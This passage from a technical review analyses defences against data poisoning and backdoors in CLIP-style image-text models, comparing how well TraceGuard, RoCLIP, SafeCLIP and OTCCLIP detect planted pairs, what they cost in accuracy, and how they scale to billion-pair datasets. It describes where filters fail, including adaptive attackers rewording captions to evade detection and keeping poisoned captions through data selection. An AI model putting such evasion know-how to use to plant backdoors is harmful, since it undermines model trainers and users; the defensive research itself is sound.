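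Unpoisoned pairs often look odd on one feature, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in their top 10%. It then picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and chooses a cut-off. For a top share $p$ of the data, let $c$ be the average count above the cut-off minus the average below it. TraceGuard chooses the $p$ that maximises $p(c-2)$ from a fixed list between 1% and 70%. For example, if the top 5% averages 3.5 and the top 10% averages 2.5, the scores are 0.058 and 0.022, so it cuts at 5%. Finally, it checks whether a rare phrase shared by many suspicious pairs, or a sharp drop in one feature, defines a better-separated group.

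Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Only eight of the 19 are attacks on image-text matching, and on those it removed an average of 98.7% of the poisoned examples and 4.5% of the clean ones. Most of the others target models that generate text about images.

TraceGuard improves on plain similarity filtering mainly against the newer attacks. With the same kind of public encoder, similarity filtering alone caught 97.4% of the patch poison and all of the targeted poison, while discarding about as much clean data as TraceGuard. It caught 26.3% of the BadCLIP++ poison, while TraceGuard caught 100%. After TraceGuard's filtering, BadCLIP++ succeeded about 4% of the time instead of 89%.

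Huang and colleagues' filter caught only 4.8% of the patch poison in this comparison, hardly better than chance, although it had ranked the same kind of attack almost perfectly in their own tests. The encoder is the most likely reason. If Li and colleagues scored the data with a clean pretrained model, a dog photo with a small patch would still look like a dog to that model and have many neighbours.

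### Where TraceGuard fails

Detecting most of the poisoned pairs doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the pairs planted by *ToxicTextCLIP*, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. The detection percentages are consistent with a total of 900 planted pairs, so about 78 would have remained. In a separate test, the attack's success rate was 78.98% after removing only the detected poison and 1.55% after removing all of it.

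TraceGuard's perfect score on BadCLIP++ is also fragile. It comes from a dataset with about 0.3% poisoned pairs, judging by the removal figures. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the poison rate, TraceGuard caught none of the BadCLIP++ pairs at any of the four rates they tried below 5%. It also missed nearly all of them when the data included three other attacks. Changing the encoder from ViT-B/32 to the closely related ViT-B/16 cut detection from 100% to 1%. With SigLIP, a similar model from Google, TraceGuard missed every targeted pair.

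Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Varying the wording of the planted captions did not help BadCLIP++. Changing the images as well, with four alternative wordings, cut detection to 1%, but the attack then succeeded only 8% of the time even without a defence, which is consistent with the reinforcement argument. An attack on image search that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger was more successful. With two alternative wordings, detection fell from 100% to 12.67%, and success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Without a defence, this attack was no weaker than before, so evading detection by these six features does not always make an attack less effective.

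On data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture of several sources. In the mixture, it discarded 41% of the CC3M pairs but only 6% to 7% of those from MSCOCO. The method always removes something, since its fallback is to cut the top 1%. A trainer who combines sources could therefore lose much of one of them even when none of the data is poisoned.

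### The retest of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on six attacks. Five used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and the 2022 attack on image search used MSCOCO. They ran official code with recommended settings where they could, and compared each defended model with an undefended one. The table shows changes in percentage points, so a negative number is good for attack success and bad for performance on clean data:

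| Attack | RoCLIP: success | RoCLIP: clean | SafeCLIP: success | SafeCLIP: clean | TraceGuard: success | TraceGuard: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | −15.38 | −14.89 | +75.00 | −51.35 | −37.50 | +3.78 |
| Targeted | 0 | −12.97 | −12.50 | −76.76 | −100 | +1.08 |
| 2022 search attack | −20.76 | −58.99 | −19.81 | −74.50 | −19.81 | −0.49 |
| BadCLIP | 0 | +25.46 | −0.06 | −2.56 | −69.72 | +0.28 |
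| ToxicTextCLIP | −92.92 | −17.80 | −4.57 | −55.43 | +0.92 | −1.19 |
| BadCLIP++ | −85.40 | −5.20 | −64.40 | −25.20 | −88.20 | −2.40 |

These results are far worse than those Yang and colleagues found in their own tests, where SafeCLIP stopped nearly every attack and kept accuracy about level with ordinary training.

The strangest result is that the patch attack's success rate rose by 75 points under SafeCLIP. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the attack must have succeeded at most 25% of the time on the undefended model in that comparison. Another filter in the same test lowered the patch's success rate by 87.5 points, so the rate on its undefended model must have been at least 87.5%. The "matched" undefended models were evidently very different. Most of the patch results also move in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests eight test images, so the increase under SafeCLIP would be six images.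 A model that has lost half its accuracy may also give the attacker's label to many images with or without the trigger.

RoCLIP's 25-point gain on clean data under BadCLIP has a similar problem. Undefended models scored about 58% in Li and colleagues' other tests of this attack. A 25-point gain from there would put RoCLIP at 83%, well above the best model that OpenAI reported in 2021. The table's columns therefore can't safely be compared with one another.

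SafeCLIP probably loses accuracy on clean data because it was applied to models that were already pretrained. Li and colleagues don't report the starting weights, but training from scratch on 100,000 web pairs doesn't reach 58% accuracy, so at least some of the models must have been pretrained. SafeCLIP had also badly damaged a pretrained model in the BadCLIP++ experiments. But when Huang and colleagues used SafeCLIP to train a model from scratch on CC3M, its accuracy was 17.2%, compared with 17.0% for ordinary training.

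The small dataset is a less likely cause. RoCLIP had stopped both attacks in its original experiments with 100,000 pairs, and SafeCLIP had worked on the 80,000 pairs of MSCOCO. Both defences failed against targeted poisoning in Huang and colleagues' larger run, but that test used a single image.

RoCLIP performed better against ToxicTextCLIP in Li and colleagues' tests than in earlier work. It lowered the attack's success rate by 92.92 points, to at most about 7%. In the attack's original tests on CC3M, targeted poisoning and the sentence trigger each succeeded more than 70% of the time against RoCLIP. Li and colleagues don't specify which version of the attack they ran, so the two results may be for different versions.

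If they do, neither the training schedule nor the amount of data explains the gap well. RoCLIP's recommended 24 epochs should have helped the attacker more than the original test's 10. The higher poison rate should also have helped the attacker, since the 900 planted pairs would be 0.9% of the data, roughly ten times the combined rate for all targets in the original targeted test. A pretrained model might match images to the right captions from the start, which would help RoCLIP, but then targeted poisoning should have failed too, and RoCLIP did not reduce it at all.

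Tuning is the more plausible explanation. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, RoCLIP barely changed the model's accuracy, and a plain patch still succeeded 91% of the time. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model with RoCLIP at the same learning rate, the patch succeeded only 2.36% of the time, but accuracy fell from 58.69% to 40.37%. Accuracy also fell by 17.80 points when RoCLIP worked against ToxicTextCLIP. The defence may have been much stronger in some of these runs than in others, because of the matching frequency, the number of training steps or some other setting. The targeted test doesn't fit this pattern, since RoCLIP lowered accuracy by 12.97 points there and stopped nothing. Confirming the explanation would require the clean accuracy of the defended models in the original *ToxicTextCLIP* tests, which that paper does not report, and the training settings that Li and colleagues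 left out.

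## What the defences cost in accuracy

According to the papers that introduced them, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP reduce accuracy little or not at all, at least with standard settings, and sometimes improve it. But the measured drops in accuracy vary widely, even among models trained from scratch. For RoCLIP on ImageNet alone, the drop ranges from 3 to nearly 14 percentage points.

### RoCLIP on a million pairs

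In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a RoCLIP model on CC1M for 24 epochs, with matching in every third epoch ($K=3$). They then tested both on ten sets of labelled images. Accuracies are in per cent, and "guessing" is what a random choice of class would score:

| Test set | Guessing | Zero-shot, ordinary | Zero-shot, RoCLIP | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
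| Caltech-101 (objects) | 1.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 45.8 | 57.8 |
| Food | 1.0 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| Textures | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 48.2 | 55.2 |
| Pet breeds | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Car models | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 20.4 |
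| Aircraft | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 24.9 | 32.6 |
| Average | 2.0 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 48.8 | 54.7 |

RoCLIP reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy by nearly a third. Yang and colleagues call its zero-shot accuracy on par with ordinary training, and the averages look similar. But accuracy could hardly have fallen on half of the test sets, because the ordinary model does no better than guessing on flowers and aircraft, and only slightly better on cars, pets and textures.

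Accuracy varies from one training run to the next, so such a drop may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of this variation. They trained eight ordinary models on the same 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, each with a different backdoor in at most 0.1% of the data. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 16.2% to 17.2% on ImageNet and from 26.4% to 37.4% on CIFAR-10. RoCLIP's 4.8-point drop on CIFAR-10 could therefore easily be chance, but its 3-point drop on ImageNet probably isn't.

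Matching in every second epoch, the setting for heavy attacks, reduces accuracy much more clearly. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary training. The linear probe also lost its gains, falling from 79.0% to 69.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.8% to 46.6% on CIFAR-100. The only intended change was that the model spent 12 of its 24 epochs on replacement captions instead of 8, so the matching itself must lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues list the same accuracies for four poison rates between 0.005% and 1%, which suggests that they measured them only once.

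### Three tests on ImageNet

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared RoCLIP with SafeCLIP on CC3M. Averaged over the ten test sets, RoCLIP lost 9.7 points of zero-shot accuracy and SafeCLIP gained 0.9. The next table compares their ImageNet results with those from the 2023 test and from Huang and colleagues, whose figures are averages over eight attacks:

| Test | Training pairs | Ordinary | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
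|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 9.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 million | 19.4 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 16.7 | 12.9 | 17.1 |

The 2024 comparison was uneven because RoCLIP trained for 24 epochs and the other two for 48. RoCLIP also used $K=2$, so it trained on the original pairs for only 12 epochs, a quarter as many as the ordinary model.

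Even so, lack of training on the original pairs can't be the main reason for RoCLIP's 5.8%, because SafeCLIP reached 18.2% without training on them much more. SafeCLIP's safe set began with 17.8% of CC3M and grew by one percentage point per epoch, which adds up to about 16 full passes over the data by epoch 48. SafeCLIP had the advantage of training on the best-matched pairs, and it also used the remaining images and captions separately. But a gap of more than 12 points suggests that RoCLIP's 12 epochs of replacement captions damaged the model.

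RoCLIP did better in Huang and colleagues' tests, with accuracy between 12.2% and 12.8% in seven backdoor runs. They don't report how often it matched captions, but if they used the default $K=3$, that would explain much of the difference. RoCLIP's accuracy was higher, at 15.2%, in the run with targeted poisoning, but the defence failed completely in that run.

### How much comes from augmentation

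RoCLIP's gains on the linear probe look odd for a method that replaces correct captions with less reliable ones. They come from augmentation, which RoCLIP uses in every epoch and the ordinary model went without. Yang and colleagues separated its effect from that of the pool in their 2023 experiment with 100,000 pairs. Linear-probe accuracies were:

| Test set | Neither | Augmentation only | Pool only | Both |
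|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 72.9 | 60.1 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.4 | 48.4 | 36.5 | 39.6 |

RoCLIP was 5.0 points more accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. It was less accurate than a model trained with the same augmentation but no pool, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. The second comparison shows how much accuracy the matching loses, since anyone can use augmentation without RoCLIP. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement comes from augmentation.

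The same experiment doesn't include zero-shot accuracy, which matching may well reduce more. The image vectors can improve even if the captions are wrong, but zero-shot classification also needs the link between images and words, which RoCLIP disturbs.

SafeCLIP has a similar confound, because it also trains on augmented images and captions. Yang and colleagues compared it with ordinary CLIP training but not with a CLIP model trained with the same augmentation. The augmentation may therefore explain the gain of 0.9 points, and holding back pairs could still lower accuracy.

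Huang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. After filtering the poison out of CC3M, they retrained models with and without an added nearest-neighbour loss similar to SafeCLIP's. The loss raised average ImageNet accuracy from 16.4% to 17.6%, even though almost no attack remained. SafeCLIP's accuracy was 17.1%, between the two. Its defence may therefore lower ImageNet accuracy by about half a point in this setting, with the drop hidden by a larger gain from the extra loss.

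### One ordinary model in four papers

Zhang and colleagues report that OTCCLIP has the best accuracies of these defences, averaging 13.1% zero-shot on CC1M. Most of the other figures in their comparison are older. Those for ordinary training and RoCLIP match the 2023 RoCLIP results on every test set, and those for SafeCLIP match an early draft of the SafeCLIP paper.

| Method | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Linear probe, average | Success of targeted poisoning | Where the accuracies first appeared |
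|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.4 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 93.75 | RoCLIP paper |
| RoCLIP | 9.3 | 6.6 | 54.7 | 56.25 | RoCLIP paper |
| SafeCLIP | 11.7 | 9.9 | 51.3 | 6.25 | SafeCLIP draft |
| OTCCLIP | 13.1 | 10.5 | 56.7 | 0 | OTCCLIP paper |

The accuracy and attack success rate listed for RoCLIP can't belong to the same model. The listed success rate is 56.25%, but targeted poisoning succeeded for 12.5% of the targets in the 2023 run that produced the accuracies. SafeCLIP's figures have the same problem, because the success rates reported in the draft, 0% and 6.25%, were for two amounts of poison that Zhang and colleagues did not use. The table therefore can't show how much either defence reduces accuracy for a given level of protection.

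OTCCLIP also trained for 32 epochs with batches of 256, compared with 24 epochs and batches of 512 for the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they altered the training images, but they may well have, since OTCCLIP's linear-probe results are within 2.3 points of RoCLIP's on nine of the ten test sets.

Zhang and colleagues write that OTCCLIP improves accuracy on all ten test sets, but its zero-shot accuracy on the food and cars test sets is slightly lower than that of ordinary training. More than 90% of the total gain comes from Caltech-101, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. OTCCLIP gains 7 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than the range among Huang and colleagues' ordinary models, and 0.9 points on ImageNet, which is about the same as the range there. It probably avoids RoCLIP's loss on ImageNet, since its accuracy there is 10.5%, far above RoCLIP's 6.6%. It is unknown whether OTCCLIP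 beats ordinary training when both use the same settings.

The SafeCLIP draft and the published SafeCLIP paper both reuse the accuracies of the same ordinary model from 2023. The published paper compares them with SafeCLIP's 64-epoch run, which is 40 epochs longer than the ordinary model's, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy SafeCLIP loses in a long run. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), which presents a method for repairing finished models, also lists 9.60% for the ordinary model and 6.63% for RoCLIP. If the 2023 run turned out unusually badly, every defence compared with it looks better than it should.

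### Where the accuracy goes

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP lose accuracy when they give an image a wrong replacement caption, which happens most often early in training. The matching epoch then pulls the image's embedding towards that caption's, which makes the same kind of mistake more likely next time. The ordinary epochs correct some of this by training on the original captions, but they make up only half of training when $K=2$, compared with two-thirds when $K=3$.

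Matching images to captions more accurately reduces the loss in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OTCCLIP's comparison of regions and words with whole-vector matching, zero-shot accuracy fell from 10.5% to 8.6% on ImageNet and from 15.4% to 11.3% on CIFAR-100.

The pool may also not contain a good caption. It holds 2% of the captions at any time, so if $n$ captions in the dataset mention a class, the chance that none of them is in the pool is about

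$$0.98^n$$

For a class with 30 captions, that is 55%. In the million captions examined for the *ToxicTextCLIP* attack, more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30. So a photo of a rare bird will often get a caption about some other bird, or none at all. This fits RoCLIP's results. At $K=3$, it lost 31% of its accuracy on ImageNet but only 14% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are common things such as cats and trucks.

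Experiments with pool size partly support this explanation. With RoCLIP, increasing the pool from 0.2% to about 20% of a small dataset raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.9% to 41.1%. OTCCLIP was much less sensitive, scoring 9.6% on ImageNet with a pool of 1,024 captions and 10.5% with 10,000.

Even a correct replacement can lose detail. Suppose a photo of a terrier and a photo of a husky are in the same batch, and both get the caption "a dog in the park". The loss now contains this caption twice, once with each photo as the right answer. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the caption assigns to the two photos. The part of the loss that starts from these captions is proportional to

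$$-\log p_1-\log p_2,\qquad p_1+p_2\le 1$$

When two photos share a replacement caption, the summed loss over the two copies of the caption is smallest when the model assigns each photo a probability of one half. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is 1.83, and making them equal lowers it to 1.39. Training therefore pushes the two photos towards being equally similar to the caption. Their original captions might have named the breeds shown, which would have trained the model to tell the photos apart. If $m$ photos share a replacement, the average loss over the $m$ copies of the caption is at least $\log m$, however good the model becomes.

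SafeCLIP avoids both problems because it never replaces captions, but it loses information by holding back some clean pairs. For example, a photo of an unusual musical instrument may have few similar pairs to help raise its similarity to its caption during the slow pass. That similarity can stay low even if the caption is perfect, and SafeCLIP then puts the pair in the risky set, where the model can't learn that the photo and caption belong together.

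By the end of the 48-epoch run on CC3M, about 40% of the pairs should still have been in the risky set. In that experiment, SafeCLIP had 1.2 points lower ImageNet accuracy than ordinary training, although its average over the ten test sets was higher. One would expect this if rare classes suffered most, but the difference is small, and Huang and colleagues found no such loss. Comparing accuracy across classes that appear more or less often in the captions would be a better test of whether rare classes suffer most.

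### What such weak models can show

On CC1M, RoCLIP lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3 points from 9.6%, a relative loss of 31%. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2%, so there is no good reason to expect either the loss in points or the relative loss to be the same for a full-scale model.

The loss of detail could matter more in a stronger model. On pet breeds, the ordinary CC1M model scored 3.4% in zero-shot classification, where guessing would give 2.7%, so there was almost no accuracy for RoCLIP to reduce. The linear probe reached 48.2% on the same photos, so the image vectors contained information about breeds, but the model had not learned to connect it with the breeds' names. A full-scale model has learned many such names and could lose them if matching kept replacing specific captions with general ones.

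At full scale, augmentation might also mask less of the accuracy lost to the defence. Training on altered copies helps a model that has seen only a million images, but it would probably help less for one that has seen 400 million. If so, RoCLIP could lose its linear-probe gains while its wrong captions still reduced accuracy.

The linear-probe figures are low partly because Yang and colleagues fitted the ImageNet classifier on 50,000 images, or 50 per class. Their ordinary model scored 22.2%, while Huang and colleagues got about 49% with ordinary models trained on 2.3 million pairs. Models tested in the same way can still be compared, and the most reliable difference here is RoCLIP's drop in ImageNet accuracy, which appeared in all three tests and was several times larger than the variation between ordinary runs.

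## How the defences behave as the dataset grows

No published test of a pretraining defence seems to go beyond CC3M, but companies now train CLIP-style models on more than a thousand times as many pairs. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind models trained on 10 billion images and 12 billion captions. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta on web pairs in more than 300 languages, and its poster gives the total as about 5 billion pairs. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 15 billion pairs from Facebook and Instagram posts and an image encoder with 2 billion parameters.

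| Training run | Size of dataset | Images seen, counting repeats | Passes over the data | Batch size | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCLIP on CC3M | 3.3 million pairs | about 160 million | 48 | 512 | ResNet-50 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million pairs | 12.8 billion | 32 | 32,768 | up to ViT-L/14 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 5 billion pairs | 29 billion | about 6 | 75,366 | up to ViT-H/14 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion images | 40 billion | about 4 | about 32,000 | up to 1 billion parameters |

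The papers that introduced RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP never used batches larger than 512. Their largest image encoder, a ViT-B/32 in one SafeCLIP test, is about the size of the smallest SigLIP 2 encoder (86 million parameters). Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor, so a defence could do worse on a larger encoder even with the same data. The three defences were also designed for the ordinary contrastive loss, whereas SigLIP 2 uses a loss that separately classifies every combination of image and caption in the batch as matching or not.

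### SafeCLIP at three sizes

SafeCLIP is the only one of the three with a published measurement across dataset sizes. Yang and colleagues ran its warm-up on 100,000 pairs, on CC1M and on CC3M, always with a poison rate of 0.05%, and examined the first safe set. They give one poison rate per dataset, "per attack", which probably means for one target. It is unclear whether this rate is a share of the safe set or of the whole dataset, so the table converts it both ways:

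| Dataset | False captions planted per target | Data in the safe set | Reported poison rate | Left per target, if a share of the safe set | Left per target, if a share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs | 50 | 6.25% | 0.00176% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| CC1M | 500 | 11.38% | 0.000375% | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| CC3M | 1,650 | 17.79% | 0.000606% | 3.6 | 20 |

The rate drops between 100,000 and a million pairs, then rises by about 60% between CC1M and CC3M. Yang and colleagues emphasise the drop and conclude that SafeCLIP can protect training on large datasets, but the number of poisoned pairs in the safe set grows with each increase in dataset size. Over all 16 targets, that number goes from about 7 to 57 between CC1M and CC3M if the rate is a share of the safe set, or from 60 to 320 if it is a share of the whole dataset.

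Some evidence supports each conversion. The total of 7 on CC1M agrees with the paper's separate test of the warm-up, but taking a share of the whole dataset gives suspiciously round numbers, with exactly 60 pairs over 16 targets on CC1M and 20 per target on CC3M.

If the lower counts are right, the rise in the rate could be chance. At CC3M's rate, CC1M's safe set would contain about 11 poisoned pairs, and finding 7 instead would not be unusual. If the higher counts are right, the safe set contains 60 where 97 would be expected, which is less likely to be chance. However, copies of the same photo probably tend to pass or fail the filter together, which would make large chance differences more common.

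The length of SafeCLIP's slow pass may also be a real cause. With batches of 512, the pass takes about 1,950 batches on CC1M and 6,450 on CC3M. The learning rate is the same on both, so the model learns more from the pass on CC3M. That would bring more clean pairs into the safe set, as the table shows, but it would also teach the model more of the poison.

The counts grow partly because the attacker planted more pairs. If the rate is a share of the safe set, the filter let through 0.22% of the planted pairs at 100,000 pairs, 0.09% on CC1M and 0.22% on CC3M. The other conversion gives 3.5%, 0.75% and 1.2%. Under either conversion, the filter works best on CC1M, and about as well or better on CC3M than on the smallest dataset.

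Even the lower count for CC3M, 3.6 pairs per target, is above the three with which Carlini and Terzis achieved a 40% success rate on the same dataset. Yet all 16 targeted attacks on CC3M failed against SafeCLIP. If each had had a 40% chance of success, all 16 would fail in only about one in 3,500 runs. The remaining pairs must therefore do less harm than in ordinary training, perhaps because SafeCLIP alters the images and can remove a pair at the next ranking. They may also belong to only a few of the targets.

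### Counts and rates

The model trains on each planted pair once per pass, however many other pairs the dataset contains. If an attacker plants 500 pairs and the dataset then grows tenfold, the poison rate falls by 90% but the model still trains on 500 planted pairs per pass, so the count may matter more than the rate. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 planted pairs made an equally strong backdoor in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

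Additional clean data did help when there were very few planted pairs, though. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, 15 planted pairs among 15 million worked only half as often as three among 3 million.

A larger dataset could also help SafeCLIP, because an attacker who can plant 500 pairs can't necessarily plant more when the dataset grows. The slow pass relies on clean cat pairs outnumbering the false captions on a cat photo. Yang and colleagues kept the poison rate fixed in their scaling test, so it could not show this benefit. If one caption in 500 is about a cat, clean cat pairs outnumber false captions by four to one on both CC1M and CC3M. With 500 false captions in a dataset of 400 million pairs, there would be 800,000 clean cat pairs, or 1,600 for each false caption.

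Extrapolating the rate from CC3M would therefore be misleading. At 400 million pairs, that rate would leave about 430 or 2,400 false captions per target in the safe set, depending on the conversion, but only if the attacker had planted 200,000 per target. A more useful test would plant the same 500 pairs in increasingly large datasets. The RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP papers don't report such a test.

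The number of planted pairs that reach training also depends on how a company selects its data. Chuang and colleagues match each caption against a long list of concepts and thin out the common ones. Let $c$ be the number of captions that mention a concept and $t$ a threshold. A caption that matches only this concept stays in the dataset with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{t}{c}\right)$$

The earlier English version of MetaCLIP used a threshold of 170,000. If 1.7 million captions mentioned trucks, it would keep a tenth of those that matched no other concept, so an attacker who planted 500 such captions would have about 50 left. But a caption stays if any one of its concepts is selected, so the attacker could probably keep all 500 by adding a rare place name to each.

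This selection doesn't check whether a caption describes its image, and Chuang and colleagues deliberately avoid filters that rely on another model. Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, scored their pairs with an existing MetaCLIP model and got the best results when they dropped pairs with a similarity below 0.25 and slightly softened the training labels. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.7% to 72.8%. They wanted to remove noise, but their method is close to the 2022 poisoning filter of Yang, He and colleagues, which used a threshold of 0.20. Their filter should stop crude false captions, though probably not those of BadCLIP++, which still describe their images.

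### Too few passes for SafeCLIP

SafeCLIP adds 1% of the dataset to the safe set in each epoch. It starts with 11.4% on CC1M, so it would need about 89 epochs to use every pair, plus six epochs of preparation. It starts with 17.8% on CC3M and would need 83. The 64-epoch run on CC1M reached 80% sooner than this arithmetic allows, and the starting share of about 15% in the paper's early draft would fit better. Using every pair would also mean using all the poison, so the aim is to use most of the pairs.

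Current large runs are far too short for this schedule. The preparation alone takes six passes over the data (five single-modality epochs and one slow pass), as many as the whole MetaCLIP 2 run. A run as long as SigLIP 2's would end before the slow pass began.

If training ran for 32 passes, as OpenAI's originally did, 26 would remain after the preparation. A safe set that started at 17.8% of the data would grow to about 43% by the end. The model would have trained on matched images and captions for the equivalent of about 8 full passes, a quarter of the usual amount.

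The problem looks less serious when training is measured in batches. SafeCLIP's 48 epochs on CC3M take about 309,000 batches, and MetaCLIP 2's six passes take only slightly more, about 385,000, because its batches are much larger. SafeCLIP could rank the pairs every few thousand batches instead of once per epoch. On CC1M, the safe set grows by 1% of the dataset every 1,950 batches. At that pace, it would grow from 11.4% to the whole dataset in about 173,000 batches, less than half of a MetaCLIP 2 run. Five warm-up epochs of 1,950 batches each would use only about 15% of MetaCLIP 2's data.

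Nobody seems to have tested whether the safe set's growth has to be limited per batch or per epoch. When growth of 5% per epoch let six more attacks succeed, the dataset had only 100,000 pairs, so an epoch was probably a few hundred batches. That result is consistent with either kind of limit.

Some large runs already include something like SafeCLIP's warm-up. Mishra and colleagues first train their image encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of images, without any text. In one version, they use an existing language model as the text encoder and leave it almost unchanged. Contrastive training then starts with encoders that already organise images and texts well, which is the purpose of SafeCLIP's first five epochs. But between these stages, the image encoder also learns to predict hashtags written by users, who could include an attacker.

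RoCLIP has a similar problem with short runs. If it matches captions in every third epoch, a four-epoch run contains one matching epoch, and the model has seen every poisoned pair twice before that epoch begins. Matching in every second epoch gives two matching epochs. A trainer could alternate between groups of batches instead, but the published experiments alternate only by epoch.

### Training time

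RoCLIP adds about 6% to the length of an epoch, nearly all of it from augmentation. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues measured time and memory with three pool sizes on 100,000 pairs:

| Training | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 506.0 | 37.5 |
| Augmentation only | 537.0 | 39.3 |
| Augmentation and a pool of 256 | 538.3 | 39.4 |
| Augmentation and a pool of 2,048 | 538.7 | 39.6 |
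| Augmentation and a pool of 21,845 | 539.5 | 39.5 |

Making the pool 85 times larger added about one second. The differences in memory use between the pools look like measurement noise, since the middle pool used the most. All three pools are too small to affect time or memory noticeably, so the test is little help in predicting what a pool of several million captions would need.

SafeCLIP lengthens training by 29.84%, according to Yang and colleagues. The figure follows from their separate timings if a run has 32 epochs. Measured in ordinary epochs, the preparation takes 5 + 1, the first division of the data takes 0.35, and each later update takes 0.1. For a run of $E$ epochs, the added share is

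$$\frac{5+1+0.35+0.1E}{E}$$

Each part grows in proportion to the dataset, so more data alone doesn't change the percentage of added training time, but training for fewer epochs raises it. By the formula, SafeCLIP would add 116% to the training time with six epochs and 169% with four. Using one warm-up epoch instead of five would reduce the added training time to 17% over 32 epochs and 49% over six.

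The updates may also take more than 0.1 of an epoch in a long run. To save time, Yang and colleagues score only the 30% of pairs that ranked highest in the previous epoch. On CC1M the safe set outgrows that 30% after about 19 epochs, and adding more pairs then requires scoring more of the data. If every update took as long as the first division, the updates would add about 54% to the training time over 32 epochs. Filters that run before training avoid this repeated scoring.

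### A caption pool for 400 million pairs

RoCLIP's pool holds 2% of the captions, which would be 8 million for a dataset of 400 million pairs. Mishra and colleagues give the width of CLIP's basic text encoder as 512. At 512 numbers per caption and two bytes per number, the pool would take up about 8 GB, which fits on one modern graphics processor.

To find the nearest caption, RoCLIP has to compare each image with all 8 million. That takes

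$$8{,}000{,}000\times 512\approx 4.1\text{ billion}$$

multiplications per image, roughly as many as a ResNet-50 needs to process the image once. Training on an image costs about three times as much as processing it, so the search would add about a third to the image encoder's work in a matching epoch. For a ViT-H/14, which does about 40 times as much work per image, it would add less than 1%.

The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset size, because both the number of images and the size of the pool increase. A matching epoch needs 20 billion comparisons on CC1M and 3.2 million billion on 400 million pairs. With MetaCLIP 2's 5 billion pairs, the pool would hold 100 million captions and take up about 100 GB, so a trainer would have to spread it over several processors. The search would then add about 10% to the computation for a ViT-H/14. These rough estimates ignore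 the time needed to move data between processors, but they suggest that a 2% pool is practical for large encoders. Approximate search methods could reduce the computation.

The age of the stored vectors may be a bigger problem. A caption's vector stays in the pool for 39 batches on CC1M. It would stay for 244 batches with 400 million pairs and a batch size of 32,768, and for about 1,300 with MetaCLIP 2's data and batch size. The text encoder keeps changing during that time, so the search would compare new image vectors with increasingly outdated caption vectors. This would matter most early in training, when the encoder changes fastest and matches are already poor.

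The alternative is a pool of fixed size. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 captions on every dataset, which also limits the computation needed for OTCCLIP's slower matching. But a batch of 32,768 pairs is more than three times the size of that pool. Each batch would replace the whole pool, and on average at least three images would have to share each caption that the matching used. This sharing makes it harder for the model to learn to distinguish those images. The published tests used batches of 512, so the problem could hardly have arisen in them.

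A small fixed pool would also lack rare subjects. Suppose one caption in a million mentions a particular species of beetle. A dataset of 400 million pairs would have 400 such captions, perhaps enough for a model to learn the name. A 2% pool (8 million captions) would contain about eight of them at any time, while a fixed pool of 20,000 would contain none 98% of the time, so photos of the beetle would almost always get a caption about something else in matching epochs. A test on CC1M can't detect this loss because CC1M would have only one caption about the beetle, too few to learn from. As a compromise, a fixed pool of a million captions would include at least one beetle caption about 63% of the time and take an eighth as much computation to search as the 2% pool.
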